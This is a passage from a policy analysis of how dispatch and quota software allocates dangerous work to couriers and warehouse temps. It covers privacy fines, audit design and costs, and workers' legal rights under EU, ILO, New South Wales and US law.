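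Italy's privacy regulator fined Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021. The violations included a failure to assess the data-protection risks of its algorithm, according to the law firm Willkie (2021). A second fine, of €5 million in November 2024, concerned the data of more than 35,000 couriers (Eurofound, *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches*, 2024). Foodinho had again broken the rule on impact assessments, as well as one on automated decisions, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines. The company said it would not contest the corrective measures and got 90 more days to carry them out (University of Padova Human Rights Centre). The regulator also fined Deliveroo €2.5 million, partly because the algorithms that managed about 8,000 workers were not transparent (IAPP, *Garante serves up 2.5M euro fine over gig worker privacy*).

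None of these cases seems to have compared injury risk between groups of couriers, even though one began with a death. A privacy regulator decides whether a company handled personal data lawfully, so it could find that a company had explained its scoring system properly without checking which couriers rode in storms.

EDRi's *Italian DPA's €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers' rights* invites trade unions in countries such as Spain, Germany and Romania to rely on the decision without repeating the investigation. Unions could reuse its facts about the software's design, because Glovo's parent company supplies the same platform to the whole group, but they could not reuse an injury audit in this way, because even the weights in the courier score differed from city to city.

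### Workers' own records

Workers in Europe can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and a union can pool the data they receive. Binns and colleagues studied pay using data that 258 Uber drivers volunteered.

A similar project could study injuries if it also asked each person about crashes. At the injury rate that New York estimated for e-bike and moped couriers, 258 people working full-time would have about 80 injuries that led to time off work in a year. That would be just about enough to detect a doubling of risk between two equal-sized groups. The project would need to recruit couriers before they were hurt, because people who have already crashed may be more eager to join.

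Workers' records are less complete than a regulator's. Couriers can obtain records of the offers they received, but not of those the software sent to others. A comparison would need volunteers from both groups, including couriers who deliver only on Saturdays and may not care much about the results. Riders who rent an account would have to request their records through its registered owner. Workers with insecure contracts may also be afraid to take part. Håkansta and colleagues found that Swedish retail workers with such contracts were reluctant to raise problems because they might lose extra shifts.

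### Privacy and trade secrets

An injury audit needs sensitive data on where people were, when they worked and what injuries they had. A leak could harm a rider without residence papers more than an unfair dispatch rule would. In a small warehouse, a table of injuries by task and contract might identify the one temp who hurt a shoulder in the freezer.

Removing names solves part of the problem. Seattle matches workers across companies by postcode and the first digit and last four digits of their phone numbers. In a postcode with 300 workers whose numbers start with the same digit, only four or five pairs would match by chance. This method is accurate enough for counting workers, but not for linking one person to a hospital record. To make those links, a separate body could hold the names, match the records and give the auditor only coded results. The law would also have to stop immigration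 authorities from obtaining the names.

Publishing only averages would protect privacy more fully but make the audit impossible, as Seattle's data show. Deleting old records does the same. Glovo told inspectors in 2023 that it kept couriers' data for up to ten years, but it later deleted its shift records. Requiring the company to keep coded records for a fixed period and then delete them would serve both privacy and auditing better than letting it choose.

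The trade-secret objection is stronger against publishing an algorithm than against auditing it. Most of the audit requires the software's inputs and results, not its code. To replay the original rule, the auditor could run the code on the company's own computers. New York signed confidentiality agreements with the app companies and still published detailed figures on pay and working time. However, outsiders cannot check conclusions based on secret data. Companies may also worry that couriers would exploit a published rule, but ANSES does not accept fraud prevention as a justification for secrecy.

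### Cost and who should pay

The cost of an audit depends mainly on whether the data already exist. Seattle Office of Labor Standards (2026) offered $130,000 for a consultant to study app workers' conditions before and after the city's pay law. The five largest companies there complete about 10 million offers a year, so the study would cost 1.3 cents per offer. An audit that linked injuries to assignments would probably cost more, but even $1 million would be only 10 cents per offer. An audit would be harder for a single warehouse. At $60,000, it would cost 20 cents for each of the 300,000 hours in the example and cover only 12 injuries. Auditing many sites together would cost less per site and be more informative.

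If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid findings that could lose the next contract. Companies should still run their own checks, because they can change a rule and see the result within weeks. But they can keep the results to themselves, as Amazon did with Project Soteria until senators investigated.

A levy would make companies pay for audits without letting them pick the auditor. Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Seattle Invests in Gig Workers to Ensure They Know Their Rights* (2026) describes how a licensing fee on app companies pays for $534,000 of outreach over two years by two organisations, which the city chose through a competition. A similar fee could pay for audits, with workers' representatives helping to choose the auditing groups and rate the danger. Companies might pass the cost on to customers or couriers, but a few cents per delivery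 is not a strong reason to reject the levy. For warehouses, the levy should cover every hour worked on the site, including hours worked by agency and subcontracted staff, so that a company can't reduce its bill by outsourcing the most dangerous jobs.

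## Legal rights to refuse, contest and inspect

An audit may show that software assigns the most dangerous work to the least secure workers, but someone with legal power still has to make the company change the software. What workers can do themselves depends heavily on where they live and what contract they have, as two invented cases illustrate.

The table lists the legal rights each worker could rely on in December 2026 in two cases. In the first, a self-employed courier declines a delivery in a storm and now gets about 14 offers an evening, down from about 20. In the second, an agency warehouse picker averages 108 items an hour against a target of 120 and gets a written warning.

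| Law | Courier | Picker | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Explanation and review of the drop in offers | Usually nothing | Four of 27 states met the deadline |
| EU AI Act | Possibly an explanation | Possibly an explanation | Main duties probably delayed until December 2027 |
| International convention on platform work | Right to leave dangerous work, written explanation | Usually nothing | Not in force |
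| New South Wales law on digital work systems | Safe allocation of work, union inspection | The same | Passed, but main duties apparently not in force |
| US warehouse quota laws | Nothing | Written target, limits on the target, own speed data | In force in California, New York and other states |

### The right to stop dangerous work

Employees in the EU and the United States may stop work that puts them in immediate danger, within limits. An EU directive from 1989 protects workers who leave their post because of "serious, imminent and unavoidable danger". The US rule is stricter. It protects an employee who refuses a task only if a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury, there is no time to get an inspection and the employee has no reasonable alternative. Where possible, the employee must also have asked the employer to fix the problem. An employee punished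 for refusing has 30 days to complain to OSHA, and only the government can take the employer to court under that rule.

Riding a bicycle in a violent storm could meet either test, but neither law covers people who are genuinely self-employed. In 2021, after a gig workers' union won a court case, Britain extended its law from employees to a middle category that includes Uber drivers. The safety law in New South Wales, Australia, also counts contractors and agency staff as workers. It lets them stop work if they reasonably fear a serious risk from an immediate hazard, and forbids companies to treat them worse for it.

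In Europe and the United States, the agency picker has the right to stop work as an employee, but the right covers imminent threats, such as a pallet that is about to collapse. It usually does not cover a target that wears out a shoulder over six months, because no single lift is especially dangerous. The courier usually lacks the right, even though it covers the kind of danger couriers face.

### The international convention

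In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted a treaty that would extend the right to couriers. The *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires states that ratify it to let platform workers, whatever their employment status, leave a situation they reasonably believe is an imminent and serious danger "without suffering undue consequences". The worker must tell the platform without delay.

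*The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) gives the example of a rider who stops delivering in severe weather. De Stefano, a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, argues that platforms could not penalise the rider, even through automated systems. That seems a fair reading, but it may not protect a courier who declines an offer instead of abandoning a delivery. A platform could argue that someone who never set out had no dangerous situation to leave. It could also say that its software counts all refusals alike and could not detect the storm.

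The courier would have a stronger claim to an explanation. The convention requires platforms to explain in writing, on request, any significant decision that harms a worker's access to work. De Stefano thinks a driver who suddenly gets fewer trips should learn whether acceptance rates, cancellations or ratings were relevant. The right to a review is narrower and covers only withheld pay, suspension, deactivation and termination. The courier might find out that declining the delivery caused the drop, yet have no right to a review. De Stefano argues that "suspension" elsewhere in the convention can include hidden downgrading of an account. If a court applied that reading here, the courier could get a review too.

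The courier cannot use any of this yet. The convention comes into force a year after two states have ratified it, so June 2027 was the earliest possible date. It will bind only states that ratify it, and those states can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers. *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, a summary by Littler, a law firm that represents employers, reports that the vote was 406 to 8, with the United States among those against.

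### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives a self-employed courier both an explanation and a review. In a country that has put it into national law, the courier could proceed as follows:

1. Read the information that the platform has to provide about its automated systems, including the main factors in their decisions and how a courier's own behaviour affects them.
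2. Ask why offers fell. The platform must explain without undue delay and provide a human contact.
3. Ask for a review. The platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks.
4. If the decision violated the courier's rights, require the platform to correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

The last step is the weak one because the courier has to identify a right that the decision violated, and the directive does not itself forbid platforms from ranking couriers by how often they accept offers. A platform could reply, truthfully and on time, that the courier gets fewer offers because they declined too many, and change nothing. The courier would have a stronger case in a country whose law also bans penalties for refusing unsafe work.

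A human must make any decision that restricts, suspends or closes an account, or that does equivalent harm. A lawyer for the courier could argue that losing 30% of all offers is equivalent to a restriction. The platform would probably answer that it made no such decision and that the ranking simply changed.

The directive also requires platforms to assess whether their automated systems could cause accidents, strain or psychological harm, to take preventive measures, and to avoid using the systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers. These rules would suit the storm case well, but they protect only employees, whereas the right to an explanation also covers self-employed couriers.

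This makes employment status very important. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Human Rights Watch researchers Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) cite a European Commission estimate that companies wrongly treat one in five platform workers as self-employed. If the facts show that a platform controls the work, the directive presumes that the courier is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. But *A window of opportunity at risk*, an analysis of Germany's plans, notes that earlier drafts listed specific signs of control, while the final text largely leaves them to each state. A courier may need to win a long dispute about status before the platform has to assess the danger.

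At least every two years, platforms must also work with workers' representatives to evaluate how their automated decisions affect everyone who works through them, including the self-employed. The evaluation must consider working conditions and equal treatment where relevant. This is the closest these laws come to requiring a regular audit, but a platform could complete the evaluation without comparing injuries between couriers who depend on the platform and those who don't.

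The directive does little for the picker, because an ordinary temp agency is not a platform, though one that hands out shifts through an app might be. A 1991 EU directive is more useful. It entitles agency workers to the same level of health and safety protection as the staff of the company they work in, and makes that company responsible for their safety on the job. A union could argue that a warehouse breaches this by giving temps all the freezer shifts, although the warehouse might reply that anyone working in the freezer gets the same protective gear.

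#### Missed deadlines

EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. Haász (2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, a Hungarian news article based on reporting by EUobserver. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli add that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. Unions warn that some governments plan to use the directive's implementation to weaken existing labour laws, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*.

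A courier in Berlin generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. The courier could ask a German court to interpret existing law in line with the directive, or in principle sue the state for losses caused by its delay in implementing it. Data-protection law is more likely to help. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. The European Commission can also take late states to court, but this is slow. Germany was fined €34 million over its late whistleblower law in 2025, more than three years after the deadline for that law.

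### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, could help both workers because it is not limited to platforms. It classes AI as high-risk when employers use it to allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. A learning system that ranks couriers by how often they accept offers fits this description, but one that only picks the nearest courier may not, even if it sends the same few people down an unlit road every night.

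The EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to assess and reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers must tell workers before using these systems and keep the automatic logs for at least six months, which would preserve some of the evidence an auditor needs. Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask what part the system played in it. The Act does not create a right to refuse a task.

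These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027, so neither the courier nor the picker can rely on them yet.

### New South Wales

New South Wales has instead made the safe allocation of work part of ordinary workplace safety law. The *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026*, which the state's parliament passed in February 2026, requires a business to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that its software's allocation of work does not put a worker's health and safety at risk. The business must also consider whether the allocation leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance metrics, excessive surveillance or unlawful discrimination.

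This duty covers both couriers and pickers. According to *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, a summary by the state's safety regulator, SafeWork NSW, the law's primary duty extends to anyone whose work a business influences or directs. Workers don't have to complain first or prove that the software was designed to punish refusals. The legal question is whether the system puts couriers at risk, and there is a good argument that sending fewer offers to those who refuse to ride in storms does, because it teaches them to accept.

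The duty applies less clearly to unequal treatment. Discrimination law covers grounds such as race, sex and disability, but not normally temp status. A warehouse that gives temps most of the heavy pallets would breach the duty if the loads were unsafe for those temps, but probably not merely because permanent staff lifted less.

The Act also strengthens union inspection. Union officials with a safety permit can, with at least 48 hours' notice, require a business to help them access and inspect a digital system relevant to a suspected breach. Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, an analysis by a commercial law firm, puts the maximum fine for a company that refuses at A$66,770. Permit holders could already inspect any work system, as SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* explains. The Act adds the duty to help, which matters because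 officials can learn very little from a server if no one will run a query for them.

The main duties and the new power cannot start until at least a month after the regulator publishes guidelines on inspection. In mid-2026 it was still consulting on the guidelines, and the duties appear not to have started since. The opposition has promised to repeal the changes if it wins the next election, due in March 2027.

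### US warehouse quota laws

California passed the first American warehouse quota law in 2021, according to Littler's *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws*. The law covers employers with at least 100 employees at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state, including those that staff their warehouses through agencies.

Employers must tell workers in writing how many tasks they have to complete and what discipline they could face if they don't, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California's Warehouse Quotas* (2024). RTTNews' *Amazon Fined $5.9 Mln By California For Labor Law Violations* adds that a quota may not prevent workers from taking breaks, using the bathroom or complying with safety laws. Workers who think a quota prevents any of these can ask for their own speed data from the past 90 days. If an employer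 punishes a worker within 90 days of such a request, the law presumes retaliation.

If nobody had told the picker about the target of 120 in writing, the warning would be unlawful. If the picker did know about it, the question would be whether the target left enough time for rest breaks and trips to the bathroom. The target amounts to 960 items over an eight-hour shift. At an average of 28 seconds each, they take 448 minutes, which leaves 32 minutes for two ten-minute breaks and the bathroom. But if the software gives this picker heavier goods that take 32 seconds each, 960 items take 512 minutes, longer than the whole shift. Even at 108 items an hour, the picker would have had only 19 minutes free and must have cut the breaks short.

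The same target can be lawful for one picker and unlawful for another, depending on which items the software assigns them. To judge whether a target is lawful, a picker would need to know the mix of items as well as the speed, but would have no right under this law to see what colleagues received.

The laws do not otherwise limit the speed of work. A target that leaves time for every break is legal even if workers are injured trying to meet it, unless it conflicts with another safety rule. The United States has had no federal ergonomics standard since Congress repealed one in 2001. California has a rule on repetitive strain, but it applies only after more than one worker has been hurt doing the same job.

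New York's quota law took effect in 2023 and has similar rules on disclosure and breaks. A second New York law, in force since June 2025, addresses injury risk more directly by requiring large warehouse employers to have jobs evaluated for the risk of strain and to reduce that risk. Minnesota, Washington and Oregon also have quota laws. Rhode Island followed in 2026 with a law requiring a written description of workers' tasks and quotas, according to 94HJY's *Governor McKee Ceremonially Signs Warehouse Worker Protection Act* (2026), a local radio report.

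Minnesota must investigate any warehouse whose injury rate is at least 30% above the industry average. California's law sets a higher threshold for considering an investigation, at 50% above the average. A warehouse with Amazon's overall injury rate for 2023 would have been 36% above the average for all US warehouses, which meets Minnesota's threshold but not California's. Such thresholds direct inspectors to dangerous sites without anyone having to complain. But they also give companies another reason to leave injuries out of their logs, and they miss sites where temporary workers suffer most of the injuries but the overall rate is average.

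#### Enforcement against Amazon

In 2024, California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5,901,700 over two warehouses. The fine covered 59,017 violations at $100 each, according to 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations*. The commissioner's office had contacted more than 1,000 employers and let those in breach correct their practices, but it said Amazon "declined to engage", according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Fined Nearly $6M over Warehouse Quotas in California* reports one worker's account of being warned for missing a target by one point without knowing what the target was.

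Amazon argued that it had no quotas to disclose because it compared workers with their peers. The commissioner replied that this was exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent. Software that warns the slowest 5% of workers has no fixed number to disclose, because the threshold depends on how fast everyone else works. If Amazon's argument succeeded, any company could avoid the law by ranking its workers instead of giving them a target. Amazon appealed, according to SHRM's *Amazon Fined $5.9M for Alleged Violations of Warehouse Quotas Law*, and no outcome seems to be public.

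The fine equals less than two hours of Amazon's 2023 profit. It may be enough to get the company to provide written notices, which cost very little, but it is far too small to make Amazon slow the pace of work in its warehouses.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how quota laws affect injuries. The commissioner said that undisclosed quotas pressure workers to work faster and can lead to more injuries. That is plausible, but disclosure could either reduce or increase injuries. A picker doing 130 items an hour out of fear might slow down on learning that the target is 120, while one doing 108 might speed up.

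Researchers could use OSHA's site-level files to run a reasonable test of whether California's quota law affected injury rates. They could compare rates before and after 2022 at California warehouses with more than 100 workers, at smaller independent ones that the law doesn't cover, and at warehouses of both sizes in states without a quota law. They would have to run the comparison with and without Amazon, because its size could determine the result, and account for the pandemic's disruption.

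### Appeals after the event

Most of these rights let workers contest a decision after the company has made it. If the courier had accepted the delivery and broken a leg, an explanation would not have undone the injury. The picker can get a warning cancelled, but that does not reverse the months of strain that came before it.

Appeals could still prevent some injuries by making it cheaper to refuse. In the earlier example, a courier accepted a delivery in the storm that paid $2 too little for the risk, because declining would have cost $3 in lost work. If appeals reversed half of all such penalties, the expected cost of declining would fall to $1.50, and the courier would be better off declining. But at $12 an hour, the 20 minutes spent on an appeal form would be worth $4, more than the penalty. A ban on penalties for declined offers, like Seattle's, spares couriers this calculation if it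 is enforced.

Appeals are more worthwhile when the stakes are higher. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. People with a grievance may have been more willing to answer, but this many reversals suggests that a review can correct real mistakes. Workers whose accounts are blocked also know that something has happened, unlike couriers who slowly drop down a ranking.

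The courier in the storm case can only suspect that the refusal led to fewer offers. If offers arrive at random, a courier who averages 20 a night will get 14 or fewer on about one night in ten. Ten nights averaging 14 would make chance an unlikely explanation, but by then the courier would have lost about 60 offers, and the cause could still be a seasonal fall in orders or an influx of new couriers. The platform can check this in minutes because it can see everyone's offers, so the law should require it to show that the refusal played no part.

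Individual complaints also don't reveal patterns. Suppose 50 couriers who depend on a platform each get 12 deliveries up an icy hill in one winter, while 50 others get six each. Every courier who asks about a delivery may be told truthfully that they were the nearest one available. None of them learns that their group got twice as many of these deliveries as the other, and a reviewer who checks one decision at a time will find nothing to correct.

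Appeals can widen the gap between temporary and permanent workers. Suppose a warehouse wrongly warns 20 temps and 10 permanent employees in a year. Half of the permanent employees appeal but only a tenth of the temps do, and every appeal succeeds. That leaves 18 temps and five permanent employees with wrongful warnings. The ratio of temps to permanent employees with such warnings has risen from two to more than three, although the process treated everyone who appealed fairly. These figures are invented, but agency workers in Britain and retail workers with insecure contracts in Sweden have told researchers that they could lose shifts if they complained. Inspectors who relied only on complaints would therefore visit the permanent staff first.

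### Collective rights and union inspection

A union or other representative body can compare many workers' records, spread the cost of a case and complain without naming the temp who raised the problem. In 2020, unions won a ruling in Bologna against Deliveroo's shift-allocation system, which gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of sickness or a strike. A single rider would have struggled to show how the system treated people who were ill. But the case was slow, and Deliveroo had stopped using the system by the time the court ruled.

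The EU directive gives workers' representatives a role before any harm occurs. Platforms must consult them before making substantial changes to automated systems, and large platforms must pay for an expert to assist the representatives. A representative could then ask whether a new dispatch rule counts refusals made in storms. The directive also requires platforms to provide a private channel through which workers can contact one another, which would help couriers who never meet discover that they are all being sent to the same icy hill.

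But unions do not always represent the least secure workers. At the British supermarket warehouse where agency workers did most of the picking, the union had agreed to the rule that kept those workers out of the loading area. A union whose members are mostly permanent staff has little reason to ask for the heavy pallets to be shared. The New South Wales power also depends on a suspected breach, and officials may hear of few if temps keep quiet. Inspection would protect temps better if the law required officials to check how work is divided between contract types whenever they examine a system.

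Regulators have wider powers than unions and no members to favour, but they cannot inspect every workplace. In *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), the ACTU, Australia's union federation, argues that unions should be able to prosecute safety breaches when a regulator is unable or unwilling to. It also welcomes a national review, published in October 2026, that recommends a strategy on the risks of AI, including those related to work allocation and intensity.

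### Employers' objections

Business groups in New South Wales fought the new law mainly over union access. Business NSW's *HEAVY‑HANDED AI RULES SET TO SLUG NSW BUSINESS* (2026) warned of a heavy burden on hundreds of thousands of businesses and said union officials could get into company emails and basic scheduling software. Business NSW wanted only government inspectors to have access. The concern about emails was reasonable, and parliament later removed the word "software" from the definition of a digital work system. "Algorithm" and "automation" are still very broad terms, so the guidelines will have to narrow the definition considerably.

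Relying on inspectors alone would be expensive. By Business NSW's own figures, the state had recently appointed 51 inspectors for A$127 million, or about A$2.5 million each, presumably over several years. A union official's visit costs the public almost nothing, but it takes up staff time at the business, and an official in a pay dispute might use a visit as leverage. The notice period, the need for a suspected breach and access to an industrial tribunal should limit that tactic.

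Employers also object that the new duty duplicates existing law. Mallesons reports that many commentators think the existing duty of care already covered algorithms, which makes a specific duty unnecessary. They may be right about the law, but then businesses should already have been checking their allocation software, and the new duty should add little to the cost of complying. That makes it difficult to argue that the duty is also a heavy new burden.

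The case against duplication is stronger in Europe, where one dispatch system may need a data-protection assessment, an evaluation every two years under the Platform Work Directive and a workplace safety assessment, and may eventually have to comply with the AI Act. A platform could reasonably ask to do this once, with one set of data. Yet despite the overlap, a self-employed courier can still fall outside the workplace safety assessment, the only one that deals directly with accidents.

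Couriers are most likely to share the objection about flexibility. Many value choosing when to work, and employment can take away the freedom to turn down orders, as it does for riders with labour contracts in China. A courier who became an employee to gain the directive's safety protection might then have to work in a storm unless the danger was serious enough to meet the legal test for refusing. Legislators can protect couriers without making them employees. The New South Wales law, once it starts, will make platforms responsible for how their software allocates work to self-employed couriers.
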